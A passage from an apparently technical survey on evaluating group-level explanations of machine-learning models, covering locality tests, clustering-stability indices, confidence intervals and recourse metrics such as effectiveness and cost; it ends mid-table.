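For LIME they ran experiments instead of proving a theorem, and found that it also gives weight to unused features. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, 2021) shows a related problem with a model that returns 2*x*₂² if *x*₁ is positive and −*x*₂² otherwise. At *x*₂ = 2, the exact SHAP value of *x*₁ is 3.75 for every positive *x*₁, whether 0.01 or 3, and −3.75 for every negative one. LIME's attributions were also constant on each side of zero. Yet one might expect *x*₁ to matter most close to zero, where the output jumps from −4 to 8.

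### CohEx's test

Meng and colleagues measure locality by changing the model outside the group:

1. Fix the groups and compute each group's explanation, *e*ⱼ.
2. For each group, build an altered model that gives the original output for every input inside the group. For each input outside, it gives a random output with probability *p* and the original output otherwise. The random output is a random class or, for numerical predictions, a value drawn from the distribution of the labels.
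3. Compute the group's explanation again with the altered model, giving *ẽ*ⱼ.
4. Add up the squared changes over all features and groups, and average the result over many random alterations.

As a formula,

locality loss(*p*) = E[Σⱼ ‖*e*ⱼ − *ẽ*ⱼ‖²].

The four employees illustrate a simplified version of the test, in which the altered model gives every self-employed applicant a score of 0 instead of a random one. With all applicants as background, the average absolute attributions change from (3, 2, 2) to (3, 0, 1), so the loss for this group is 0 + 4 + 1 = 5. With only employees as background, they are (4, 0, 0) for both models and the loss is 0. With signed averages, the loss would be 0 for either background, so the test would not detect the leak.

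CohEx had the lowest loss in all of Meng and colleagues' comparisons, but the loss also depends on the number of groups and the size of the attributions. It adds up the groups without averaging, so eight groups with the same leak have twice the loss of four. Attributions also tend to shrink when the background is narrow. Dividing each group's squared change by ‖*e*ⱼ‖² helps correct for their size, though not when the explanation is close to zero.

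An evaluator also has to decide what counts as outside the group. In Meng and colleagues' notation, a group is a set of cases from the dataset. Taken literally, this would let the test randomise the output for an ordinary employee who isn't in the data. It makes more sense to define the group as a region and alter the model only outside it.

The test keeps the groups fixed, so it does not evaluate how the method drew them. If the model starts treating the self-employed differently, a method could reasonably draw different groups. Locality only requires that the explanation of a given group stay the same.

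### How CohEx recomputes and regroups

CohEx's alternation between explaining and regrouping is its way of achieving locality. It has five steps:

1. Choose some cases at random as centroids and assign every case to the nearest one.
2. Recompute each member's attributions using only its group as data, and average them.
3. Search for better groups by adding and removing centroids. Cases still go to the nearest centroid, but the search scores each grouping by how similar the members' attributions are.
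4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss has stopped falling for a set number of rounds.
5. Start again from other random centroids several times, and keep the result with the lowest loss.

The loop in CohEx resembles k-means, which alternates between assigning cases to centroids and moving the centroids. K-means converges because both steps reduce the same error. In CohEx, regrouping reduces the loss for the current attributions, but recomputing the attributions can raise it again. For example, regrouping might lower the loss from 100 to 80, and recomputing might then raise it to 110. Without a stopping rule, the method could alternate between the same two groupings forever. The rule in step 4 guarantees that the search ends, but not that it ends at the best grouping or even a stable one. With ten starts, 20 rounds per start and four groups, CohEx also has to explain a whole group 800 times.

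In the patient data, recomputing the attributions allowed CohEx to find a group for which family history ranks first. Regrouping alone could not have produced this group, because when Meng and colleagues computed LIME's attributions only once, age was more important than family history for almost every patient.

Some explainers, such as gradients, use no background data. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as a feature changes slightly. Recomputing it within a group gives the same result, so CohEx needs only one pass, and Meng and colleagues warn that the result may not be local. That warning seems too pessimistic for plain gradients, since an employee's gradient is 1 for income and 0 for savings whatever the model does for the self-employed. It is more relevant to methods that average gradients over noisy copies of an input, because those copies can cross the boundary between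 groups.

### Mixed cases that leave the group

Restricting the background to members does not always keep the queries inside the group, because SHAP combines one person's features with another's. In the earlier centroid-based group, patients are members if age/100 + 2 × family fraction is below 1.2. An 80-year-old with a family fraction of 0.1 belongs to it, and so does a 20-year-old with a fraction of 0.45. If SHAP replaces the older patient's family fraction with the younger one's, it queries the model about an 80-year-old with a fraction of 0.45, who scores 1.7 and is far outside the group.

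This cannot happen in a box-shaped group, such as patients aged 20 to 40 with a fraction below 0.5, because any mixture of two members is also inside the box. The theory of Laberge and colleagues requires rectangular regions for this reason. Tree methods that restrict the background to each leaf can therefore make SHAP exactly local, while CohEx's centroids make it only approximately local. LIME can also produce copies outside the group, even when it starts from the group's data, because it usually varies features independently.

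Mixed cases can also be unlike anything in the data. Mase and colleagues calculated Shapley values for the predicted house price in one Boston neighbourhood, using an average neighbourhood as the baseline, and found that crime was the most important feature. They attribute this to the calculation's use of an artificial neighbourhood, far from any real one, for which the model's prediction was probably unreliable. Their own method, cohort Shapley, uses only real cases. It averages the predictions for cases that resemble the target on some features, and measures how the average changes as it requires similarity on more of them. By this measure, crime was among the least important features.

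Running cohort Shapley on a group's members alone would make it local for a group of any shape. However, it can assign importance to a feature the model does not use if that feature is correlated with one the model does use. In the Boston example, it gave considerable importance to land zoning, which the model hardly used.

A dishonest developer can also exploit mixed cases. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues describe how a model can detect artificial inputs and give them fair predictions while discriminating against real people, so its SHAP values look harmless. In their experiments, attributions were harder to manipulate when the background cases were close to the one being explained.

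### R-LOCO

Amoukou and Brunel's own method, R-LOCO, avoids mixed cases by training one model with all the features and, for each feature, another model without it. For each case, it lists how much the prediction error rises when each feature is left out. It then clusters the cases by these lists and explains each cluster with the average of its members' lists. The method needs only a fixed set of inputs and outputs, so it suits an auditor who cannot query the model.

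Suppose income and savings in the lender example each have a variance of 1, and error means squared error. For employees, R-LOCO gives income an importance of 1, savings 0, as locality requires, and employment status 0.5. Status gets 0.5 because a model without it has to use the same mix of income and savings for everyone. If the lender's model multiplied the savings of self-employed people by ten, the importance of status for employees would rise to 25.25, even though the model's predictions for employees would not change.

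Amoukou and Brunel's theorem on R-LOCO is therefore too broad. It states that if a cluster lies inside one linear region, its attributions depend only on the formula for that region. The proof covers only features that do not define the boundaries, and their own calculation for a similar model gives the switching feature an importance that depends on both formulas. The result holds for the other features, and small clustering mistakes have a limited effect. For example, if 10 of the 100 cases in the employees' cluster were self-employed, savings would get an importance of about 0.1.

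The experiments used three artificial models with known regions. In the simplest, the output is *X*₁ + *X*₂ or *X*₃ + *X*₄, depending on the sign of *X*₆, and *X*₅ has no effect. For each method, the table shows how many of the top-ranked features are used in the case's own region, averaged over 50 runs.

| Method | Linear model | Model with squares and roots | Model with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
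| R-LOCO with the true regions | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| The same measure without groups | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| SHAP | 41% | 30% | 44% |

R-LOCO's lead over SHAP is probably smaller than it looks. On the linear model, exact SHAP values give three quarters of the value to each feature in use and one quarter to each feature from the other region, so ranking features by absolute SHAP value should identify about 80 per cent of the used ones. The published figure for SHAP appears no better than the 40 per cent expected from picking two of the first five features at random, which may reflect a detail of how the experiment ranked them.

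The test also favours explanations averaged over a group. SHAP gives *X*₁ a low rank when its value is close to zero, which is reasonable for that case but counts as a mistake here. Averaging absolute SHAP values over the true region would rank the right two features first, despite the leak. Amoukou and Brunel also did not score the switching features, for which R-LOCO is not local.

On two real datasets, they set the most important features to zero and measured how much the model's error rose. R-LOCO did best on the diabetes data. On the California housing data, it was best for the top three features, and FD-Trees were slightly better after that. Clustering SHAP values and averaging them did not improve on ordinary SHAP for the diabetes data. These results are encouraging, but the test is likely to favor R-LOCO, because R-LOCO defines importance in almost the same way, as the rise in error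 when a feature is missing.

R-LOCO assigns a new case to the cluster with the smallest sum of distances to its members, which favours small clusters. For example, it would choose a cluster of 10 cases at an average distance of 5 (a sum of 50) over a cluster of 100 cases at an average distance of 1 (a sum of 100). Using the average distance would correct this. Squared errors also ignore the direction of a change in the prediction, so if a model returns *X*₂ in one region and −*X*₂ in the other, both regions look the same. Amoukou and Brunel propose adding the signed changes to each case's list, which separates the two regions.

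### What a local explanation leaves out

With a background of employees, employment status gets an attribution of zero, as does any feature that has the same value throughout a group. The explanation correctly shows that income determines employees' scores, but not why the lender ignores their savings. An employee with an income of 4 and savings of 8 scores 4, but would score 8 if self-employed. With the whole population as background, SHAP at least gives status a value of −1. Changing *Z* and running the model again is more direct and shows the full difference of 4 points.

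Readers who see the explanations for both groups can work out much of this themselves, since one mentions income and the other savings. That does not help when a model treats a whole group worse in the same way. Suppose a bank's model subtracts 20 points from everyone over 60, who make up a quarter of applicants, and makes no other use of age. The attribution of age for a 65-year-old depends on the comparison:

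| Question | Background data | Attribution of age |
|---|---|---|
| Why does this applicant score differently from others over 60? | applicants over 60 | 0 |
| Why does this applicant score differently from applicants in general? | all applicants | −15 |
| Why does this applicant score differently from younger people? | applicants aged 60 or under | −20 |

All three answers are correct, but an auditor who used only the first background to look for age discrimination would find none. Publishing each group's average score would reveal a gap, but not whether it came from age or from something else, such as lower incomes among older applicants.

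### Matching the background to the question

*The Explanation Game* (2019) recommends starting with a contrastive question, which asks why the model made this prediction rather than some other, and then choosing background cases to fit it. Group-level explanations usually address two such questions. One is how the model distinguishes between members, for which the background should be the group itself. The other is why the model treats the group differently, for which the background should be the people the reader wants to compare the group with. That may be the whole population, but a specific group, such as younger applicants, often gives a clearer answer.

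The two questions are easy to confuse in Meng and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits. The network recognised all ten digits, but they explained its predictions only for images of sevens and nines. Other methods gave pixels substantial importance for digits that were not in the sample, and CohEx reduced this importance. They count this as an improvement, and it is one for a user who wants to know how the network tells sevens from nines. But a user who wants to know why the network did not read a seven as a one would need the information that CohEx removed.

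Ghalebikesabi and colleagues present their method, Neighbourhood SHAP, as a complement to ordinary SHAP. The method gives more weight to background cases close to the one being explained, and they suggest plotting the attributions as the neighbourhood widens. In very small neighbourhoods, all attributions shrink towards zero because the case hardly differs from its background, and the estimates become less reliable where data are sparse.

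Laberge and colleagues still see a use for the whole dataset as background if users see the results of several explanation methods side by side, because disagreement between the methods reveals that features interact. They also acknowledge that separate explanations for each region give people more to take in. A second background adds to that load, so it makes sense to use the group's own members by default and add an outside comparison when the reader needs to know why the model treats the group differently. Each explanation should specify its background, because otherwise a reader cannot tell whether "age: 0" means that the model ignores age or only that everyone in the comparison is over 60.

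## Measuring stability of the groups and of their explanations

A bank that runs the same method twice may get "applicants under 30" as a group the first time and "applicants under 37" the second. The difference could come from chance, from new data or from a change in the model, and the bank should react differently to each. Stability tests separate these causes by varying one of them at a time and measuring how much the groups and their explanations change.

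| Source of change | Test | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed, the number that fixes a method's random choices | Run the method again with other seeds | Data and model |
| Sample of data | Find the groups again on resampled data | Model and seed |
| Model | Retrain the model and repeat the analysis | Cases to explain and the method's seed |
| Group boundaries | Move a threshold slightly or add a few cases, then recompute the explanation | Model and seed |

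Moving a boundary tests only the explanation. The other tests can also change group membership, so they require a way to compare two groupings.

### The Adjusted Rand Index

Group labels are arbitrary, so group 1 in one run may be group 2 in the next. The Rand index avoids this problem by measuring the share of pairs of cases that two groupings either both put together or both separate. *Hierarchical Bias-Driven Stratification for Interpretable Causal Effect Estimation* (2024) uses an adjusted version to check whether a tree method forms the same groups on different subsamples.

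Suppose one run groups six cases as 111222 and another as 112222, so only the third case moves. Six cases form 15 pairs. The move separates the third case from two others and joins it to three, so the groupings differ on five pairs and the Rand index is 10/15 = 0.67.

Unrelated groupings also agree on many pairs. With ten groups of equal size in a large dataset, two random groupings agree on about 82 per cent of pairs, mostly because both separate them. The Adjusted Rand Index (ARI) corrects for this:

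ARI = (*r* − expected *r*) / (maximum *r* − expected *r*),

where *r* is the number of pairs that both groupings put together. In the example, *r* is 4. One grouping puts 6 pairs together and the other 7, so the number expected by chance is 6 × 7/15 = 2.8. The maximum is by convention the average of 6 and 7, which is 6.5. The ARI is therefore (4 − 2.8)/(6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32. Identical groupings score 1, unrelated ones score about 0, and the index can be slightly negative.

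A score of 0.32 is low for a single moved case because that case is a sixth of the dataset. Moving one case out of 600 between two equal groups gives an ARI of 0.99, and moving 100, also a sixth, gives 0.44. Reporting the share of cases that change groups alongside the ARI helps, since most readers will find that share easier to interpret.

### CohEx's score for group membership

Meng and colleagues run a method *t* times on the same dataset and compare each later run with the first:

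cohort stability = (1/*t*) Σᵢ₌₂ᵗ ARI(*a*¹, *a*ⁱ),

where *a*ⁱ is the list of group assignments from run *i*. The sum has only *t* − 1 terms, so ten identical runs would score 9/10, or 90 per cent. But Meng and colleagues report scores of 100 per cent for REPID on the bike-rental and digit data, so they presumably divided by *t* − 1.

The corrected score still depends too much on the first run. Suppose nine of ten runs are identical and the other has an ARI of 0.3 with each of them. The score is 0.3 if the differing run comes first and (8 + 0.3)/9 = 0.92 if it comes later. Averaging over all 45 pairs of runs gives 0.86 in either case.

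A more serious limitation is that every run uses the same data. Suppose splitting applicants by age reduces a tree method's loss by 40.1 per cent, and splitting them by income reduces it by 40.0 per cent. If the method makes no random choices, it will choose age every time and score 100 per cent, although replacing a few applicants could make it choose income.

Rerunning a method on the same data shows how much its random choices matter. On the patient data, REPID scored 100 per cent with SHAP but only 47 per cent with LIME, probably because LIME generates new altered copies in each run. Generating more copies might solve that problem, and more starts might help a method that searches from random starting points, as CohEx does. Neither change would make the groups less sensitive to the sample.

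### Testing on resampled data

A stronger test has five steps:

1. Set aside some cases for comparing the groupings.
2. Draw many samples from the remaining data, either as random subsets or as bootstrap samples, which draw cases with replacement.
3. Find the groups in each sample, using the same model and seed.
4. Assign the cases set aside in step 1 to groups, using each run's definitions.
5. Calculate the ARI for every pair of runs, and report the average and the range.

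The common set of cases is necessary because the samples contain different people. In the age and income example, suppose five of ten samples lead to a split by age and five to a split by income. If the two splits are unrelated and each divides the applicants into equal halves, the ARI is 1 for the 20 pairs of runs that use the same feature and about 0 for the other 25. The average is 0.44, compared with 1 when the method was rerun on the same data. The real average would be a little lower because the thresholds would also vary between samples, which this calculation ignores.

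Measured stability depends on how much the samples overlap. *Spatial clustering of array CGH features in combination with hierarchical multiple testing* (2010), a study of genetic data, compares the groups found in the full data with those found in each round of cross-validation, which leaves out a different part of the data each time. With ten rounds, each round uses 90 per cent of the full data, so even a method that is fairly sensitive to changes in the data may look stable. Splitting the data into two separate halves avoids this overlap, but groups found in half the data will usually vary more than groups found in all of it. Evaluators should therefore report how they drew the samples.

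The ARI can also hide instability in a small group, because most pairs of cases involve larger groups. *Distilling heterogeneous treatment effects* (Huang, Tang and Kenney, 2025) proposes an index that weights all groups equally. For each member of a group, it counts the other cases that share a group with that member in either grouping, and those that do so in both. The group's score is the total of the second count divided by the total of the first. For the groupings 111222 and 112222, the four groups score 2/9, 6/9, 1/2 and 3/7, and the index is their average, 0.45. A group of five people that changes completely would lower this index noticeably even in a dataset of thousands.

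None of these indices compares the descriptions. "Under 30" and "less than eight years in work" may cover almost the same applicants and have an ARI close to 1, but they would give a reader different ideas about the model. It is therefore worth recording how often each feature appears in the group definitions and how much its thresholds vary.

### How much tree-based groups vary

Trees suit such tests because an early split determines which cases later splits can divide. Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge in *REPID* that tree-based partitioning is known to be unstable. In *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023) compared four methods that divide the data into regions and fit a linear model to the black box's predictions in each, repeating each simulation 100 times.

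In one simulation, the effect of one feature changed gradually with the value of another. At one setting, the SLIM method divided the data into anywhere from 2 to 14 regions, although its fidelity on new data hardly varied (mean *R*² 0.981, standard deviation 0.006). In another simulation, the true relationship had four distinct regions, and both SLIM and the GUIDE method produced four regions in all 100 runs. The other two methods produced widely varying numbers of regions because they tended to split on a less suitable feature.

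The stopping rule also contributed to the variation. SLIM produced 2 to 14 regions when each split had to reduce the error by at least 10 per cent, but only 2 to 6 when it had to reduce it by at least 15 per cent. If the true improvement is close to the threshold, small differences between samples can determine whether the tree keeps splitting.

Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues assigned a common evaluation dataset to the regions from each run, as in the test above. But they used the unadjusted Rand index and compared only trees with the same number of regions, because that number affects the index. Since this leaves out pairs of runs with different numbers of regions, a reader also needs the range of region counts, which they report separately.

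GADGET's results show that stability also depends on the kind of local effect a method uses. Herbinger and colleagues simulated data in which one feature determined whether another had a positive or negative effect, and repeated the analysis 30 times with a neural network. When the correlation between the two features was 0.7 or lower, GADGET always chose the right feature for the first split. At a correlation of 0.9, it did so in 70 per cent of runs with the kind of curves that REPID uses, 97 per cent with SHAP and 100 per cent with accumulated local effects, which measure small changes around real cases. REPID's curves and SHAP both require querying the model about combinations of feature values that rarely occur, where a neural network's outputs can be erratic.

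Medical researchers face a similar problem when they look for groups of patients who respond differently to a treatment. Huang and colleagues compared two methods on data from a trial with 1,056 HIV patients. The causal tree method searches for groups directly in the patients' outcomes, while the distilled tree method trains a flexible model to predict the treatment's effect and then fits a tree to its predictions. Huang and colleagues randomly split the data in half 100 times. Causal trees used no single feature in more than 82 per cent of the splits, while distilled trees used two features, immune cell count and starting weight, in more than 94 per cent.

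The result is encouraging for group-level explanations, which also summarise a model's outputs instead of noisy real outcomes. But a feature can appear in every run with a different threshold, and a method that creates many groups is more likely to include any given feature. Virtual twins, a third method in the study, consistently used three clinically relevant features but also created many complicated groups from other features.

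### Adding one case to a group

When the groups stay fixed, an evaluator can test how easily their explanations change. Meng and colleagues add one random case *x* to each group and measure

importance stability loss = E[Σⱼ ‖*e*ⱼ − *e*(*X*ⱼ ∪ {*x*})‖²],

where *e*ⱼ is the group's original explanation and *e*(*X*ⱼ ∪ {*x*}) is the explanation with the extra case. A lower loss means a more stable explanation.

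Large groups have an advantage in this test. Suppose the average attribution of income in a group is 2, the added case has an attribution of 12, and the other attributions stay the same. The average then rises by 10 divided by the new group size, so it changes less in a large group.

| Members before | Average before | Average after | Squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 | (18 + 12)/10 = 3 | 1 |
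| 99 | 2 | (198 + 12)/100 = 2.1 | 0.01 |

The large group's loss is 100 times smaller, although the explanation fits the new case equally badly. This result is correct, because averages over many members are more stable, but it means a method can improve its score by forming one huge group and a few small ones that resemble it. Multiplying each squared change by the square of the new group size removes this advantage and gives 100 in both rows, which is the squared distance between the new case and the group's average. With fixed attributions, the test therefore measures only group size and homogeneity.

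The stability score is more informative when the explainer recomputes every attribution with the new case in the background data. Meng and colleagues did this for CohEx and allowed the competing methods to do the same. But REPID's published loss of 2.11 on the bike-rental data is surprisingly high, since the members' average squared distance from their group's explanation was only 1.16. One extra case could hardly have such an effect unless the groups were very small. The original explanations may have used the whole dataset as background and the new ones only the group. If so, the score mostly measures the effect of changing the background.

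A random case may also come from far outside the group, which makes it a poor way to imitate a small error in the group's boundary. Moving the boundary itself is more realistic. For example, the group "under 30" might have 190 members with an average income attribution of 4. If raising the limit to 31 adds ten applicants with an average of 1, the group's average falls only to 3.85, so the exact age limit matters little to the explanation.

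### Confidence intervals and the search for splits

A group's explanation is usually an average over a sample, so it should come with a confidence interval. Suppose a group has 25 applicants, with an average income attribution of 3.2 and a standard deviation of 2. The standard error is 2/√25 = 0.4, and the 95 per cent interval is 3.2 ± 2.06 × 0.4, or about 2.4 to 4.0. With nine applicants and the same average and standard deviation, it would be about 1.7 to 4.7. The interval describes the uncertainty about the average for all applicants who fit the group's description, not the range of individual attributions.

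This calculation treats the attributions as independent, but in CohEx they depend on each other because members serve as background data for one another. A bootstrap that redraws the members and recomputes all their attributions accounts for this dependence.

Neither interval is reliable if the same data were used to form the groups. Suppose 100 attributions are pure noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a method tries 20 unrelated yes-or-no features, each of which divides the cases in half. The true difference between the halves is always 0, but there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one difference looks statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The largest difference would typically be about 0.42. A method that picks the split with the largest difference will pick this one, and an ordinary confidence interval does not account for the other 19 attempts.

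The remedy is to find the groups with one part of the data and estimate their explanations with another. *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (Athey and Imbens, 2015) calls this honest estimation. In its simulations of treatment effects, 90 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only 74 to 89 per cent of the time when the same data was used for both steps, and 89 to 92 per cent of the time when separate data was used.

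*Significance-First Splitting* (2026) explains that once the groups are fixed, the members in the second dataset are an ordinary random sample from each group, so their average is unbiased however complicated the search was. For small groups, the paper uses the *t* distribution instead of the normal distribution, which widens the intervals to allow for uncertainty about the standard deviation. Intervals for very small groups can still be unreliable if a few members have extreme values.

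Honest estimation leaves less data for forming the groups and for estimating results within them. When Athey and Imbens let their method use all 1,000 cases for both tasks, its mean squared error was 7 to 24 per cent lower than with two separate sets of 500. The loss of accuracy is often smaller when explaining a model, because the evaluator can get the model's predictions for additional cases without knowing their real outcomes.

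Using separate data also does not make estimates for small groups precise. *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold* (2026) took subgroups found by five algorithms and resampled the data 300 times for each, keeping the group definitions fixed, to estimate how much outcomes in a subgroup differed from those in the whole dataset. For small subgroups, the estimates varied at least as much on test data as on training data, partly because the test set usually contained even fewer members.

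*A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) recommends two checks for groups in which a medical risk model performs unusually well or badly. The first is to assign independent cases to the groups and estimate the results again, and the second is to see whether the overall pattern remains without the smallest groups. Both checks also suit explanations of groups that a method has already found. Neither shows whether the method would find the same groups again, which requires the resampling test.

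### Retraining the model

An evaluator can test the effect of retraining by training several versions of the model, explaining the same cases with each and comparing the groups. *Data-IQ* (2022) did something similar for a method that sorts cases into easy, ambiguous and hard ones. An average of 91 to 95 per cent of cases stayed in the same category across different model settings on three medical datasets, and 77 per cent did on a fourth.

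These percentages include agreement by chance. If two unrelated classifications each labelled 80 per cent of cases easy and put 10 per cent in each of the other two categories, they would still agree on 66 per cent of cases. As with the Rand index, the raw figure should be compared with the agreement expected by chance.

Explanations should sometimes change in this test. If the retrained model starts subtracting 20 points from everyone over 60, a method that still returns the old explanation for them has failed. The evaluator should therefore also measure how much the model's predictions changed within each group. A large change in the explanation with almost no change in the predictions is worth investigating, but it may still be correct. For example, if income and rent are closely related, one version of a model may use income and another rent, and both may give nearly the same scores to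 real applicants.

### What instability can reveal

Groups can vary between samples because several groupings describe the model equally well, as with SLIM's 2 to 14 regions. When an effect changes gradually, there is no natural place to draw a boundary, and the number of regions depends on how closely the explanation has to follow the change. A curve showing how the effect changes may then be more useful than a list of groups.

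Explanations that use different features can also have similar fidelity. Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Random Forests*, compared 12 ways of approximating random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. They warn that an approximation can reproduce a forest's predictions closely while relying on different variables. If resampling produces groups based on age in half of the runs and on income in the other half, with the same fidelity, the evaluator should report both groupings. Reporting only one as the explanation would hide that the data do not favour either.

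If fidelity on new cases also varies widely between runs, the groups probably reflect noise, and the evaluator needs more data or fewer groups. Sometimes only part of a grouping is unstable. *Stable discovery of interpretable subgroups via calibration in causal studies* (2020) ran a subgroup search 60 times, five times on each of 12 random divisions of the data. The full set of groups was not stable, but some groups or parts of them kept reappearing. The study therefore scored each group by how often it or part of it reappeared, giving less weight to smaller parts. In a simple version of this score, a group that reappeared unchanged in six of ten runs and at half its size in two others would get (6 + 2 × 0.5)/10 = 0.7.

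A high stability score does not show that the groups are right. Huang and colleagues found that more stable groups were usually more accurate in their simulations, but they warn that this may not hold when the underlying model has a systematic error. In a GADGET simulation with five true regions and a boosted-tree model, the faster version, which calculated SHAP values only once, went beyond its first split in just 10 per cent of runs and typically returned two regions. Its results were therefore consistent across most samples but missed most of the structure. The version that recalculated the values after each split continued in 87 per cent of runs and typically found all five regions.

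## Evaluating one recommended change for a whole group

An evaluator can test a group counterfactual such as "raise your income by 5,000" by changing each person's features as recommended, running the model again and counting the decisions that reverse. This requires no ground truth. A high count is not enough to show that the recommendation is good, because the change may still take a lot of effort, be unrealistic or be much harder for some members than for others.

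### Effectiveness, cost and number of actions

In the GLANCE paper, Kavouras and colleagues measure a set of recommended actions, *C*, in three ways. They assume that each person *x* takes the cheapest action in the set that works for them, at a cost of

rc(*C*, *x*) = min{cost(*a*, *x*) : *a* in *C* and *f*(*a*(*x*)) = 1},

where *a*(*x*) is the person's case after the action and an output of 1 is the desired decision. If *X* is the set of rejected people and *S* contains those for whom at least one action works, then

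effectiveness = |*S*| / |*X*|

average cost = (1/|*S*|) Σ_{*x* in *S*} rc(*C*, *x*)

size = |*C*|.

Suppose a bank recommends two actions to four rejected applicants. Raising income has a cost of 5 and works for the first three applicants. Repaying some debt has a cost of 2 and works only for the third. Effectiveness is 3/4, the average cost is (5 + 5 + 2)/3 = 4, and the size is 2.

Kavouras and colleagues treat effectiveness, average cost and the number of actions as competing objectives. These measures have no common unit, so any single score depends on arbitrary weights. For example, one set of actions might have an effectiveness of 60 per cent at an average cost of 1, and another 90 per cent at a cost of 3. Subtracting 0.1 from effectiveness for each unit of cost gives 0.5 and 0.6, so the second set scores higher. Subtracting 0.2 instead gives 0.4 and 0.3, so the first set scores higher.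 GLANCE therefore limits the number of actions, to four in the main experiments, and reports effectiveness and cost separately.

The cost function is also a choice. *Optimal Recourse Summaries via Bi-Objective Decision Tree Learning* (Chatzis, Liartis and colleagues, 2026) measures how many percentiles an action moves a person on each feature and uses the largest move as the cost. An action that moves someone from the 30th to the 45th percentile of income and from the 50th to the 60th of working hours has a cost of 0.15. Under this measure, raising income by 5,000 has a higher cost where many people have similar incomes, and the smaller of two changes adds nothing to the cost.

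The best single change for a group may not be the best change for any of its members. If a model approves people with an income of at least 50,000 and savings of at least 10,000, an applicant with an income of 45,000 and savings of 12,000 needs only more income, while one with an income of 55,000 and savings of 7,000 needs only more savings. Raising income by 5,000 and savings by 3,000 works for both, although each makes one unnecessary change. A method that finds the best change for each person and then picks one of those would help only one applicant.

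### One shared action or a choice of several

GLANCE's effectiveness measure counts a person as helped if any action in the set works for them. Kavouras, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2023) call this micro-effectiveness in *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups*, which introduces the auditing method FACTS. They also define macro-effectiveness, the largest share of the group that any single action helps. If action A works for persons 1 to 6 out of ten and action B for persons 5 to 10, micro-effectiveness is 100 per cent and macro-effectiveness is 60 per cent. Micro-effectiveness suits a bank that publishes a list of options and lets applicants choose, while macro-effectiveness suits an employer that can afford only one training course and wants to know how many staff it would help.

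Many group-level explanations also specify who should take which action. Suppose a rule assigns action A to persons 1 to 4 and 7, and action B to everyone else. A does not work for person 7, so effectiveness is 90 per cent. An evaluator should score such an explanation on the assigned actions, because a person who follows the rule will not try the other action.

Methods also differ in whether the members of a group share a change or a target. Consider three rejected applicants with incomes of 42,000, 45,000 and 48,000, and a model that approves at 50,000. The smallest shared increase that works for all three is 8,000, which takes them to 50,000, 53,000 and 56,000. A shared target of 50,000 requires increases of 8,000, 5,000 and 2,000. *FACEGroup* (Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues, 2025) uses targets, which it picks from real cases that received the desired decision.

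GLOBE-CE, another method, recommends the same direction of change for everyone but lets the size differ. Furman, Wielopolski and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Perspectives*, write its counterfactuals as *x′* = *x* + *k*·*d*, where *d* is the shared direction and *k* varies by person. In the income example, it could also recommend changes of 8,000, 5,000 and 2,000. This keeps each person's change small, but the GLANCE paper objects that one direction may produce as many separate actions as there are people. Effectiveness figures for the two kinds of method are therefore hard to compare unless the evaluator also counts the distinct changes.

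### Why a low average cost can mislead

GLANCE averages cost over only the people whose decision changes, so an action that helps very few people can have a low average cost. Suppose ten rejected applicants need income rises of 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 12 thousand. Raising income by 2 thousand helps only the two nearest the decision boundary, at an average cost of 2 thousand. Raising it by 10 thousand helps nine people, at an average cost of 10 thousand. The first action therefore scores five times better on average cost, although it helps far fewer people.

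This happened in GLANCE's own experiments, which included Fast AReS, a quicker version of AReS, a method that searches for a short list of rules assigning actions to subgroups. On Adult, a dataset of US census records for predicting who earns more than $50,000, Fast AReS helped only 6 to 12 per cent of people, at an average cost of 1.0. GLANCE's two versions helped more than 99 per cent, at costs between 0.7 and 6.0. Across all datasets and models, one of these versions, C-GLANCE, was always more effective than Fast AReS, but it also had a lower cost in only one of 15 comparisons.

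Kavouras and colleagues call any result below 80 per cent effectiveness impractical, which rules out all 15 results for Fast AReS. A fixed threshold can also exclude a reasonable compromise. Group-CF, the method from Warren and colleagues' user study, reached 78.4 per cent effectiveness at a cost of 5.6 in one test on home-equity credit data, so it counted as impractical. C-GLANCE reached 98.9 per cent, but at a cost of 20.

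Another remedy is to include the failures in the average. FACTS offers a version of mean cost that assigns a fixed high cost to everyone whom no action helps. With a penalty of 20, the smaller rise in the example costs 16.4 on average and the larger one 11, so the larger rise looks better. With a penalty of 10, the averages are 8.4 and 10, and the smaller rise looks better. Chatzis and colleagues instead add up the cost for everyone who receives a recommendation, whether or not it works. This counts the effort of the eight people who would raise their income by 2,000 without reversing their decision. The smaller rise then has a total cost of 20 and reverses two decisions, or 10 per reversed decision, while the larger rise has a total cost of 100 and reverses nine, or 11.1 per reversed decision.

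A clearer solution is to compare costs at the same effectiveness. In the example, helping half of the applicants takes a rise of 6,000, and helping 80 per cent takes 9,000. FACTS also works in the other direction and gives the effectiveness for each budget:

| Largest affordable rise | Decisions reversed |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20% |
| 5,000 | 40% |
| 8,000 | 70% |
| 10,000 | 90% |
| 12,000 | 100% |

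The whole curve is more informative than any one row because readers can look up the budget that is realistic for them. Fragkathoulas and colleagues summarise such curves by the area under them. These areas are comparable only when they cover the same range of budgets. For the ten applicants, the area is 47 per cent of the maximum if the budget runs from 0 to 12,000, but 73 per cent if it runs from 0 to 24,000.

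### Plausible and feasible changes

A recommended change can require little effort and reverse every decision, yet still produce cases that rarely occur. Suppose a model approves people who earn at least 1,000 a week, and the recommendation is to work ten more hours.

| Applicant | Now | After ten more hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 hours at 20 an hour: 800 | 50 hours: 1,000 |
| 2 | 30 hours at 25 an hour: 750 | 40 hours: 1,000 |
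| 3 | 60 hours at 15 an hour: 900 | 70 hours: 1,050 |

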